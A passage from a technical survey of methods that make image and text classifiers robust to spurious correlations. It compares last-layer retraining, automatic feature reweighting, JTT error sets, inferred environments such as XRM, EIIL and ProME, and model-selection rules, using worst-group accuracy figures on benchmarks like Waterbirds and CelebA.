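A more serious objection, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that whoever labels even a few validation examples must already know about the spurious correlation and define the groups to match. If they group bird photographs by bird type and background, worst-group accuracy over the resulting four groups may not reveal that the network also relies on another feature, such as the blur of one camera.

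Having to name the attribute is a minor requirement in some applications. A lender, for example, usually knows which demographic groups matter, and naming one attribute is far easier than labeling it on 162,770 photographs. But the requirement defeats the purpose for someone who turned to environment inference because nobody knew what was misleading the network.

### Spending the labels on the last layer

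People who do have group-labelled validation data can train on them instead of only tuning with them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, do this with DFR, which refits the last layer of a frozen ERM network as a logistic regression. Wang and colleagues write the refitting step as

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_g} \ell\left(h(\Phi(x)), y\right) + \gamma \|h\|^2$$

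where $\Phi$ is the frozen network, $h$ the new last layer, $\mathcal{D}_g$ the validation examples in group $g$, and $\gamma$ the weight of a penalty on large coefficients. The original DFR balances the groups by dropping examples from the larger ones.

This can work only if the frozen features contain the right information. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether they do by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on their matching background. They measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey.

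| Training birds on matching background | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds recognised the birds well when the background was removed. It had learned the shape of the bird but gave the background too much weight in the final prediction. A new last layer can change that weighting.

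Retraining the last layer does not always work. Kirichenko and colleagues also used composite images like those in the XRM experiments, in which the lower picture determines the label and the upper one is a digit. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. A new last layer still recovered the lower picture when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. Results on CMNIST conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the digit's shape almost as well as possible, while Wang and colleagues measured 70.9% worst-group accuracy for DFR and *Optimal Transport Reweighting* measured 59.8%.

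The next table compares uses of the same labels, with worst-group accuracies that Wang and colleagues collected from the original papers.

| Method | Use of group-labelled validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with GroupDRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% | 83.1% |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% | 79.0% |
| AFR | Tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% | 80.4% |
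| DFR | Fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| ProME | Fitting and tuning | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| GroupDRO | Tuning, plus training labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 83.4% |

DFR is nearly 5 points better than JTT on average and slightly better than GroupDRO. Refitting uses the labels to set every coefficient of the last layer, not just to choose among a limited number of models as tuning does. DFR is also much faster. On Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues measured 567 minutes for JTT, which repeated its error set 50 times, and 20 minutes for DFR, nearly all of it spent training the ERM model.

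DFR leads XRM, which uses no group labels, by only 0.7 points. The CivilComments column is also uncertain, since Ye and colleagues report 81.8% for DFR on that dataset.

The last layer should be fitted on examples the network has not trained on. Wang and colleagues kept their network fixed and refitted its last layer on group-balanced data. Using validation data instead of training data raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 92.5% on Waterbirds and from 87.6% to 89.4% on CelebA. The smallest training group has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. A network that has memorized 56 images probably gives them features that new images of the same kind don't share.

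Refitting the last layer helps with only some kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues found that balancing the data for the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points where one class was rare. Balancing made no difference where some attribute was rare regardless of the label, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test data had attributes that never occurred in training. DFR also needs the same knowledge as tuning. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the data it requires as a small dataset unaffected by spurious features, and building one requires knowing what those features are.

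ProME, from August 2026, still depends on group-labelled validation data. Wang and colleagues use the validation groups to keep track of promising versions of the network, fit a last layer for each, set that layer's penalty and pick the best version. They choose among versions after refitting because a network with a poor last layer may have good features. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 86.9% with a single version to 89.3% with several versions saved at fixed points in training. The same validation examples both fit each last layer and rank the results, so the ranking is somewhat optimistic.

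### Automatic feature reweighting

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) refits the last layer without training on group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train an ERM model to convergence on 80% of the training data. They then refit its last layer on the other 20%, with the weight

$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma\, \hat p_i)$$

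on example $i$. Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM model gives to the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of refitting examples in that class, and $\gamma$ controls how much poor predictions count. A second penalty, with its own weight, keeps the new layer close to the old one. On Waterbirds with $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.05$ gets about 52 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat p = 0.95$. The four groups then carry between 15% and 31% of the total weight each, although their shares of the images range from 1% to 73%.

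The ERM model did not train on these examples, so it does not need early stopping. Each setting of $\gamma$ takes under a minute to try once the features are saved. But Qiu and colleagues still choose $\gamma$ and the penalty on a validation set with group labels, and with $\gamma = 0$ the method reduces to class-balanced refitting.

When very few group labels are available, using them to tune AFR may work better than training on them. Qiu and colleagues report that AFR clearly outperforms a leading method that trains on group labels in this case. This makes sense because it is easier to choose two settings reliably from 100 labelled images than to fit 2,048 coefficients, one for each feature in the last layer of a ResNet-50.

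Other methods need even fewer settings or labels. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2023), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, also train the features and the classifier on separate parts of the data, and their method has one setting, the share of labels that goes to each. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) finds that class-balanced refitting is a strong baseline without any group labels. Its own method, SELF, uses held-out examples on which the model and an early-stopped version disagree. SELF comes close to DFR with no group annotations and under 3% of the held-out class labels.

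Yang and colleagues tested these methods across 12 datasets. Without any group labels, DFR balanced by class averaged 66.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 59.9% for ERM and 60.1% for JTT. A similar method that refits the classifier on class-balanced training data reached 66.1%.

### Worst-class accuracy

Without group labels, the simplest rule is to keep the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang and colleagues compared this with other rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy each rule fell below the best possible stopping point. The average also covers three other datasets.

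| Stop when this is highest | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −3.2 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −3.5 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Overall AUC | −12.2 | −8.2 | −10.4 | −8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | −18.6 | −13.7 | −30.9 | −15.0 |

They also found that choosing settings by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy lowered performance by less than 2 points on average across their 20 algorithms. That average includes many methods with no reference model to tune, so it doesn't show that JTT or LfF can be tuned well without group labels.

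The accuracy on class $y$ is an average over its groups,

$$\text{acc}(y) = \sum_a P(a \mid y)\, \text{acc}(y, a)$$

where $a$ is the attribute, such as the background. A rare group therefore has little influence on it. In a Waterbirds validation set with the mix of the training data, a model that looks only at the background would score 95% on both classes and 0% on both rare groups. A model that was right 90% of the time in every group would score 90% on both classes and lose.

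The rule works better when the worst group belongs to a class on which the model does worse overall. In CelebA, only 15% of the training photographs show blond people, and ERM does worse on blond women (89.1%) than on non-blond women (95.1%). Models with higher accuracy on the blond class also tend to do better on blond men.

### Inferred validation groups

Pezeshki and colleagues chose XRM's twins by the count of changed labels, then chose the final model by worst-group accuracy on the inferred validation groups. They also used the inferred groups to tune plain ERM, which isolates the effect of the selection rule because ERM ignores groups in training.

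| Dataset | Worst class | Inferred groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| CMNIST | 10.0% | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 71.7% | 69.8% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.4% |
| Average | 58.3% | 60.1% | 60.8% |

Inferred groups recover most of the benefit of human ones on average, but on CivilComments they do worse than class labels and 9 points worse than human groups. Since the twins determine the validation groups as well as the training groups, a bad split also makes validation a poor test of the final model. Bad splits should happen when the right feature is the easier one to learn, as on MCOLOR, or when many labels are wrong.

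### Pseudo-group accuracy

Neural classification trees, by Garg and colleagues, replace the classifier with a small tree. A first model trains for one to three epochs. Within each class, the examples it gets right go to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" branch, and the network then learns to predict the branch along with the class. With two classes there are four branches. The selection rule is the lowest accuracy over branches on the validation set:

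$$\min_j \; \frac{1}{|V_j|} \sum_{i \in V_j} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_i = y_i\right]$$

where $V_j$ contains the validation examples that the tree itself sends to branch $j$. Garg and colleagues used it to choose the settings, the stopping point and the depth of the tree. They keep a deeper tree only if its score is within about two standard errors of the best so far.

They checked the rule by comparing its ranking of training epochs with the ranking by true worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on a five-class version of CMNIST, 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.71 on the ISIC skin lesions and 0.43 on UMNIST, a digit task in which the digit 8 is rare. With this rule the trees reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, better than JTT with group-labelled validation data.

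The evidence is narrower than the correlations suggest. Garg and colleagues had already used the rule to choose the settings, so the test shows that the rule ranks epochs well but not whether it ranks settings well. The spurious correlation had also been removed from the validation sets of Waterbirds and the five-class CMNIST. CelebA is the best evidence because its validation set was not balanced.

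The score also measures precision rather than worst-group accuracy. All the examples in a branch have the same predicted class, so the score is how often that prediction is right, whereas worst-group accuracy is how often members of a group get the right prediction. On CelebA the score averaged 70% when true worst-group accuracy was 86%. Yang and colleagues found that worst-case precision tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises across models, so the rule could rank quite different models in the wrong order. Rare classes should make this worse, because a model that finds more of a rare class usually also produces more false positives. Garg and colleagues likewise expect severe class imbalance to cause problems.

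The rule should fail when the rare group is easy to learn. On UMNIST, ERM already reaches 93.9% on the worst group, and the first model gets many of the 8s right, so they go to the easy branch. The tree scored 93.7%, about the same as ERM.

### Which rule to use

The result of Lin and colleagues also applies to model selection rules. If the validation sets of CMNIST and MCOLOR have the same mix as the training sets, a given rule will select a shape-based model for both or a colour-based model for both. Only validation data collected under different conditions can show which feature to use for each dataset.

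The choice therefore depends on what people know about the data.

| Available | Training | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels for training and validation data | GroupDRO, with DFR as a cheap comparison | Worst-group accuracy |
| A validation set with dozens of labelled examples in every group | ERM, then DFR | Cross-validation within the labelled set |
| About 100 group labels in total | AFR, or JTT if the features of the ERM model are poor | Worst-group accuracy |
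| No group labels, but validation data from the conditions expected at test time | ERM, then a class-balanced last layer fitted on part of those data | Worst-class accuracy on the rest |
| No group labels, and validation data with the same skew as the training data | ERM with a class-balanced last layer | Worst-class accuracy |

In the last situation, XRM or a neural classification tree, each used with its own selection rule, may do much better. They are worth using if there is reason to believe the easiest feature is the wrong one, such as a known failure of the ERM model on new data. Without such a reason, a high score on the inferred groups is not evidence that the new model is better than the ERM model.

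## How good the inferred split has to be

Measuring how accurate an inferred split is requires the true group labels, which researchers have for the benchmark datasets. A split can misplace many examples and still work well, depending on which examples they are and on the training method.

### What JTT's error set contains

Liu and colleagues compared JTT's error set with the true groups after training. They reported the error set's recall (the share of the worst group it contains) and its precision (the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group). They also reported each group's enrichment, or how many times more common the group is in the error set than in the training data.

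On Waterbirds, the error set has a recall of 87.5%, so it contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Its precision is 19.1%, so it contains about 257 images in total.

| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in the error set | Share of the error set | Part of the group in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 19% | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | about 69 | 27% | 37% |
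| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | about 136 | 53% | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | about 4 | 1% | 0.1% |

More than half of the images in JTT's error set show birds on their usual background, and the set misses about half of the 240 images of birds on the unusual one. The ideal set would contain exactly those 240 images, yet JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy with this one.

Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images but 72% of the error set, probably because a briefly trained model tends to answer "landbird" when the image is unclear. In their search, Liu and colleagues chose an upweighting factor of 100 for Waterbirds. The table shows how this upweighting changes the link between background and label.

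| Share of waterbirds among | Original training data | After upweighting by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a land background | 2% | 56% |
| Images with a water background | 85% | 67% |
| All images | 23% | 64% |

In the original data, the background almost determines the label. After upweighting, waterbirds are the larger class on both backgrounds, so a model that uses only the background can do no better than always predicting "waterbird".

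### Which examples matter

Removing all waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points, to 80.7%, although the background matches the label in these images. If the upweighting factor stayed at 100, waterbirds would make up 56% of the weight on land and 13% on water, so the background would again predict the label, but in the opposite direction.

Swapping images within each group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, but Liu and colleagues found that swaps ignoring bird type did more harm. Worst-group accuracy fell significantly when they replaced the images whose background matched the bird type with random images that also had matching backgrounds. About 77% of the replacements would be landbirds on land, so the set would gain about 100 of them and lose as many waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suggest a change in label balance as one possible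 cause, and these numbers support that.

They also tried a version with perfect information about the spurious feature, using the true groups to upweight exactly the examples in which the feature points to the wrong label.

| Upweighted examples | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| JTT's error set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| All true examples that contradict the spurious feature | 75.9% | 57.2% |

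The perfect set did much worse. On CelebA, 1,387 photographs of blond men and 71,629 of women who are not blond contradict the link between gender and hair colour. Upweighting all of them by 50, the factor JTT used there, would reduce the blond class from 15% of the total weight to about 2.5%. So besides finding where the shortcut fails, the method has to balance the classes or give each combination of class and attribute its own weight.

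The error sets on the other datasets are even less pure.

| Dataset | Worst group for ERM | Error set, share of training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | about 9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation | about 30% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | about 11% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

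Blond women make up about three quarters of the CelebA error set. On CivilComments, toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention, and non-toxic ones are almost absent. The first model must have classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, so the error set is essentially the toxic class, and JTT balances the classes on this dataset. On MultiNLI, the error set contains almost a third of the training data, and the worst group is only twice as common in it as in the training data. JTT also closed the smallest part of the gap to GroupDRO on MultiNLI.

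Class balance also explains much of the gain outside JTT. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* refitted the last layer on held-out data with no group labels. With balanced classes, refitting reached 94% of DFR's performance on average over four datasets, compared with 76% without balancing. Balancing helped substantially even when the held-out data contained few examples of the worst group.

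### How biased the reference model has to be

Garg and colleagues give a formula for the share of minority examples in an error set, where a minority example is one whose spurious feature points to the wrong label. Let $\rho$ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature $a$ agrees with the label $y$. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the reference model's prediction departs from the spurious feature. An example with $a = y$ is an error only if the model departs from the feature, and an example with $a \neq y$ only if it follows the feature. Bayes' rule then gives

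$$P(a \neq y \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the numerator is $0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.049$ and the other term in the denominator is $0.02 \times 0.95 = 0.019$, so minority examples make up 72% of the errors. With $\epsilon = 0.10$, they make up 32%.

| Spurious feature agrees with label | $\epsilon = 2\%$ | $\epsilon = 5\%$ | $\epsilon = 10\%$ |
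|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 83% | 69% |
| 95% | 72% | 50% | 32% |
| 99% | 33% | 16% | 8% |

Minority examples make up exactly half of the errors when $\epsilon = 1 - \rho$. The rarer they are, the more closely the reference model has to follow the shortcut. This is awkward because people most want help finding minority examples when they are rare.

The formula uses the same $\epsilon$ for both kinds of example, but in real models the rate differs between them. JTT's reference model misclassified about 3% of the Waterbirds images with a matching background. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, the formula predicts that about 62% of the errors are minority examples, but the actual share was 46%. The model had already learned something about birds and got half of the minority images right, so it predicted against the background far more often when the background was misleading.

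An inferred group can also have high recall but low purity. The trees of Garg and colleagues sent 82% of the landbirds on water to the branch for hard landbirds and 92% of the landbirds on land to the branch for easy ones. With the training mix of 184 landbirds on water and 3,498 on land, the hard branch could therefore contain about 150 landbirds on water and 280 on land. The trees still reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy.

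### Random mistakes in the groups

Mistakes in a split do more harm when they are random. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) found that when last-layer retraining uses partly wrong domain labels, worst-group accuracy depends strongly on the quality of those labels. Its method, which ignores domain labels, could outperform existing methods when only 5% of the labels were wrong.

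If annotators mark the wrong background on a random 5% of Waterbirds images, about half of each marked rare group will be wrong. About 175 landbirds on land will be marked as on water, alongside the 175 landbirds on water that are still marked correctly. Likewise, about 53 waterbirds on water will be marked as on land, alongside 53 that really are on land. If all four marked groups got equal weight, the background would agree with the label for 75% of the total weight, compared with 50% if the marks were correct. After JTT's upweighting, the figure is about 61%, because many of the ordinary images in its error set come from the rare class.

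These results qualify an argument in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024), which attributes the gap between inferred and true groups to inaccurate inference. Accuracy matters, but two splits that misplace the same number of examples can have very different effects. The paper's method, GIC, trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute by rewarding predictions that correlate strongly with the label in the training data and differently in a second, comparison dataset. Someone therefore has to know or guess that the comparison data differ from the training data in the right way.

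### Sensitivity to the reference model

Creager and colleagues tested how EIIL depends on its reference model by varying the label noise in CMNIST. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average, and shape agrees whenever the label has not been flipped, so colour is the better predictor only when more than 15% of labels are flipped.

| Label noise | Shape agrees with label | Result |
|---|---|---|
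| Above 20% | Below 80% | EIIL matches or beats IRM with the supplied environments |
| 10% to 20% | 80% to 90% | EIIL does worse than IRM but better than ERM |
| Below 10% | Above 90% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

EIIL did well at every noise level when a hand-coded rule that uses only colour replaced the ERM reference model, so the failures came from the reference model and not from the search. If the noise is 5% and the reference model has learned shape perfectly, its errors are the mislabelled digits. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time both among the errors and among the other digits, so it looks invariant. Shape agrees with the label 0% of the time among the errors and 100% of the time among the other digits, so the second model learns to ignore it.

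The length of the first training run has a similar effect because it determines what the reference model has learned. JTT's best setting was 60 passes through the data on Waterbirds, one on CelebA and two on each of the text datasets. The difference is smaller when measured in training steps, about 4,500 on Waterbirds and 1,270 on CelebA. Even so, a good stopping point on one dataset is little help in choosing one for another.

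On Waterbirds, splitting by training error loses most of its gain over ERM when early stopping is not exact. It reached 79% with exact early stopping and 68% without it. ERM reached 61% in the comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues, so inexact stopping loses 11 of the 18 points gained. A poor split was still better than none here, unlike on CMNIST with little label noise.

### Sensitivity to the method trained on the split

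The same split can be good enough for one second-stage method and poor for another. The table compares worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO and the two simpler methods that Pezeshki and colleagues tried, equal weights and equal sizes.

| Dataset | GroupDRO, human | GroupDRO, XRM | Equal weights, human | Equal weights, XRM | Equal sizes, human | Equal sizes, XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.5% | 88.1% | 87.3% | 82.0% | 87.1% | 77.7% |
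| CelebA | 88.3% | 89.1% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 73.4% | 72.1% | 71.3% | 70.2% | 52.4% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | 73.8% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 44.6% |

On Waterbirds, XRM's groups do 1.6 points better than the human ones with GroupDRO, but 9.4 points worse when the groups are made equal in size. GroupDRO probably tolerates errors in the groups better because it can keep raising the weight of a group whose loss stays high, even if the group contains many ordinary examples. The other two methods fix the weights in advance from the group sizes, so a badly drawn group has the wrong influence throughout training.

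Cutting groups to equal size is risky even when the groups are correct. On MultiNLI, this method reached 52.4% with human groups and 72.0% with XRM's. The smallest human group has 1,521 sentence pairs, so cutting all six groups to that size leaves about 4% of the training data. On CivilComments, the inferred groups are the problem, as the method reaches 44.6% with them and 65.4% with class labels alone.

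*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* found that, for last-layer retraining, downsampling and upweighting gave similar worst-group accuracy and degraded similarly as the domain labels got worse, but downsampling varied more between runs. A last layer has few parameters to fit, which may be why discarding data does less harm there than when training a whole network.

### ProME: a split from the network in training

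Wang and colleagues object to separate reference models because an example that contradicts the first network's shortcut may not contradict the second's. They call this problem environment-representation mismatch.

Their method, ProME, makes the split from the network that it goes on to train.

1. Train the network with ERM for a short time, five passes on the three real datasets.
2. Compute a prototype for each class, which is the average feature vector of its training examples, scaled to length 1.
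3. Give each example a margin, meaning how much closer it is to the prototype of its own class than to that of the other class.
4. Split the data at the median margin into two environments.
5. Continue training the same network with an added penalty for differences between the two environments.

For two classes, the margin of an example with features $\phi(x)$ and label $y$ is

$$s(x, y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{1-y})$$

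where $\mu_y$ is the prototype of its own class. If the network has learned the background, a landbird on water lies closer to the waterbird prototype and gets a negative margin. The training objective in step 5 is

$$\bar R + \lambda \left( P_{\text{IRM}} + P_{\text{REx}} \right)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average of the two environments' losses, $P_{\text{IRM}}$ is the penalty from IRMv1, and $P_{\text{REx}}$ is the variance of the losses between environments. ProME then refits the last layer on group-labelled validation data.

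Wang and colleagues tested the mismatch claim by changing one part of the method at a time on Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Network that makes the split | Quantity used to split | Penalty | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in training | Margin | Yes | 78.9% ± 3.6 | 90.3% ± 1.8 |
| The one in training | Loss | Yes | 81.2% ± 1.1 | 91.6% ± 1.2 |
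| The one in training | Margin | No | 73.0% ± 1.0 | 90.7% ± 1.7 |
| A separate, frozen one | Margin | Yes | 69.0% ± 3.4 | 90.6% ± 1.0 |

Before refitting, a split from the network in training is 10 points better than one from the frozen network, which supports the claim. With the frozen network's split, the invariance penalty did no better than training without it. But there were only three runs, and the result could partly reflect the quality of that particular frozen network. The standard version of ProME also computes its split only once, after step 1, and keeps it fixed. The comparison therefore supports continuing to train the network that made the split, but it does not show that the split has to be updated as the features change.

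The margin gave no benefit in this test, as the ordinary loss did slightly better. In another comparison, after refitting, margins scored 90.3% and a split by an ERM model's loss scored 86.8%, but the margin version used true group labels to balance its prototypes.

After refitting the last layer, all four variants lie within 1.3 points of each other. On CivilComments, refitting shrank the spread from 10.0 points to 0.3. Someone with enough group-labelled data to refit therefore gains little from a better split. The figures before refitting matter for everyone else.

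ProME's environments are also far from pure. Wang and colleagues report that birds on the unusual background make up 68% of the low-margin environment and 1% of the other, but these figures come from test images, half of which have an unusual background. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images do, so they can make up at most about 10% of the lower half. The split placed 74% of images correctly, averaged over the usual and unusual groups, which is close to the 76% maximum for a median split on this dataset. That corresponds to about 230 of the 240 unusual images in the lower half, together with more than 2,100 usual ones.

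The paper's theoretical guarantee does not cover such a mixture. It bounds worst-group accuracy from below by

$$1 - \bar R - \sqrt{P_{\text{REx}}} - \rho$$

with $\bar R$ and $P_{\text{REx}}$ computed from error rates. Here $\rho$ no longer means agreement with the label. It is the total variation distance, a number between 0 and 1, between a true group and the inferred environment closest to it, for the group where this distance is largest. If a group makes up a share $s$ of an environment, the distance is at least $1 - s$. With four groups and only two environments, at least one group has a share of half or less, so the bound can never guarantee more than 50%. For the 56 waterbirds on land in the lower half of Waterbirds, $s$ is about 2%, and the bound guarantees nothing. Wang and colleagues did not estimate $\rho$ in their experiments.

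### Checks on a split

Some checks need no group labels. The easiest is to count the examples of each class in each part of the split. If one part is nearly all one class, as with JTT's error set on CivilComments, any gain probably comes from balancing the classes, and class-balanced retraining of the last layer may achieve the same gain with much less work. The count also shows whether any groups are very small, which would make subsampling groups to equal size risky.

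Another check is to repeat the split with different random seeds and stopping times, and to compare the overlap between the splits with what chance would give. Two random sets of 257 images from Waterbirds share about 14 images on average, so if two error sets of that size share little more than this, the split is mostly noise. For a split at the median, some disagreement is normal. Wang and colleagues prove that when the features change slightly, only examples with margins near the median can change sides. In a dataset like Waterbirds, most of these will be ordinary images, so comparing the examples with the lowest margins is more informative.

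Agreement between runs does not show that the split is right. On both CMNIST and MCOLOR, a network that always learns colour first will produce nearly the same split in each run, but on MCOLOR that split will always be harmful.

One way to test whether the split contributes anything is a placebo, which means shuffling the assignments within each class, so that the parts keep their sizes and class mix, and training the second model again. If the result is about as good as before, the split adds little beyond class balance. Comparing final models requires a score that reflects the expected change in the data, such as accuracy on a small group-labelled set. Running two second-stage methods on the same split can also help, because a gap as large as the 10 points between GroupDRO and equal sizes on XRM's Waterbirds groups suggests that the groups are impure or that one of them is too small.

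Labelling 200 examples is usually enough to check whether the split captures a suspected spurious feature. In 100 random images from JTT's Waterbirds error set, about 46 would show a bird on the unusual background, give or take 10, compared with about 3 in 100 images from outside it. One can use these shares to estimate, as in the tables above, whether the feature still predicts the label after upweighting.

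If no spurious feature is suspected, the remaining option is to look at the examples. It helps to mix images from both parts and sort them without knowing which part each came from, because people easily see patterns in any collection of photographs. It also helps to check an error set for wrong labels, since the reference model may have picked out mislabelled examples.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that a group of images with many errors may not show whether the cause is one shortcut, several, or a lack of useful evidence in the images. Their method looks for the image regions involved by comparing three networks on each image: the one under inspection, one trained for the same task on data balanced by a sensitive attribute, and one trained to predict that attribute. It treats regions that matter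 to both the inspected network and the attribute network, after accounting for the balanced one, as evidence of a shortcut. It then clusters images with similar maps of these regions.

Across five image datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, the clusters had different error rates and different mixes of subgroups, so a single map for the whole dataset would have hidden some of the patterns. But Achara and colleagues need attribute labels to train two of the three networks, so their method can show where a known attribute influences the predictions but can't find an attribute that nobody has thought of.

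## Results beyond the standard benchmarks, against plain training

Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST each contain one spurious feature that researchers knew about in advance. On data without such a feature, methods that infer groups gain less over ERM, and the size of the gain depends on which paper's ERM result serves as the baseline.

### One dataset, several baselines

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.3% in the EIIL paper, 66.4% in the runs of Pezeshki and colleagues, and 72.6% in the JTT paper. This 12-point range is larger than many of the improvements that papers report for new methods.

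Tuning with group labels, as in the JTT paper, explains only part of the difference between papers' ERM results, since Pezeshki and colleagues got 66.4% however they tuned ERM. Papers can also differ in the range of settings they try and how long they train. Some of the difference is due to chance, as Yang and colleagues measured 69.1% for ERM with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs.

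EIIL's results vary just as much. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from different papers that report both methods.

| Paper | ERM | EIIL | Difference | Access to group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues | 60.6% | 87.3% | +26.7 | EIIL: validation, ERM: none |
| Garg and colleagues | 63.3% | 87.3% | +24.0 | EIIL: validation, ERM: none |
| Creager and colleagues | 60.3% | 78.7% | +18.4 | EIIL: settings from less skewed validation data |
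| Pezeshki and colleagues | 72.6% | 78.7% | +6.1 | Both: validation |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | 66.4% | 64.5% | −1.9 | Neither |
| Huang, Liao and colleagues | 72.8% | 68.6% | −4.2 | Neither |

EIIL's largest gains over ERM come from comparisons in which EIIL had group labels for tuning and ERM did not. When both had them, EIIL gained at most 6 points, and when neither did, it did slightly worse than ERM. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because Pezeshki and colleagues copied both EIIL figures from earlier papers. It is safest to judge a reported gain against an ERM model from the same paper that had the same labels for tuning.

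### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by running every method in one code base. Their 2023 benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets, four of them medical, and they trained more than 10,000 models for it. For each algorithm and dataset, they chose the settings that did best on validation data and reran them with three random seeds.

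They start from a formula that separates the influences on a prediction. If an input $x$ consists of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Suppose a Waterbirds image shows a water background and a bird too blurred to identify. Water is the background of 95% of waterbirds, 5% of landbirds and 26% of all training images, so the middle term is about 3.7 (95/26) for "waterbird" and 0.19 (5/26) for "landbird". Multiplying by the class shares of 23% and 77% gives probabilities of 85% and 15%, so the background makes "waterbird" the more likely label even though landbirds are far more common.

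Yang and colleagues use this formula to define four kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute predicts the label in training but not at test.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute values are much rarer in training than others, but not at test.
- **Class imbalance:** some classes are much rarer in training than others, but not at test.
- **Attribute generalization:** the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training.

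By their classification, only two of the four usual benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, contain a spurious correlation. MultiNLI has only attribute imbalance, and CivilComments has attribute and class imbalance.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy when group labels are missing from both training and validation data, with models selected by worst-class accuracy. CRT (classifier retraining) refits the classifier on class-balanced data without inferring groups.

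| Dataset | Kinds of shift | ERM | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious, attribute, class | 69.1% | 75.5% | 75.0% | 71.2% | 76.3% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | Spurious, attribute, class | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 57.9% | 61.8% |
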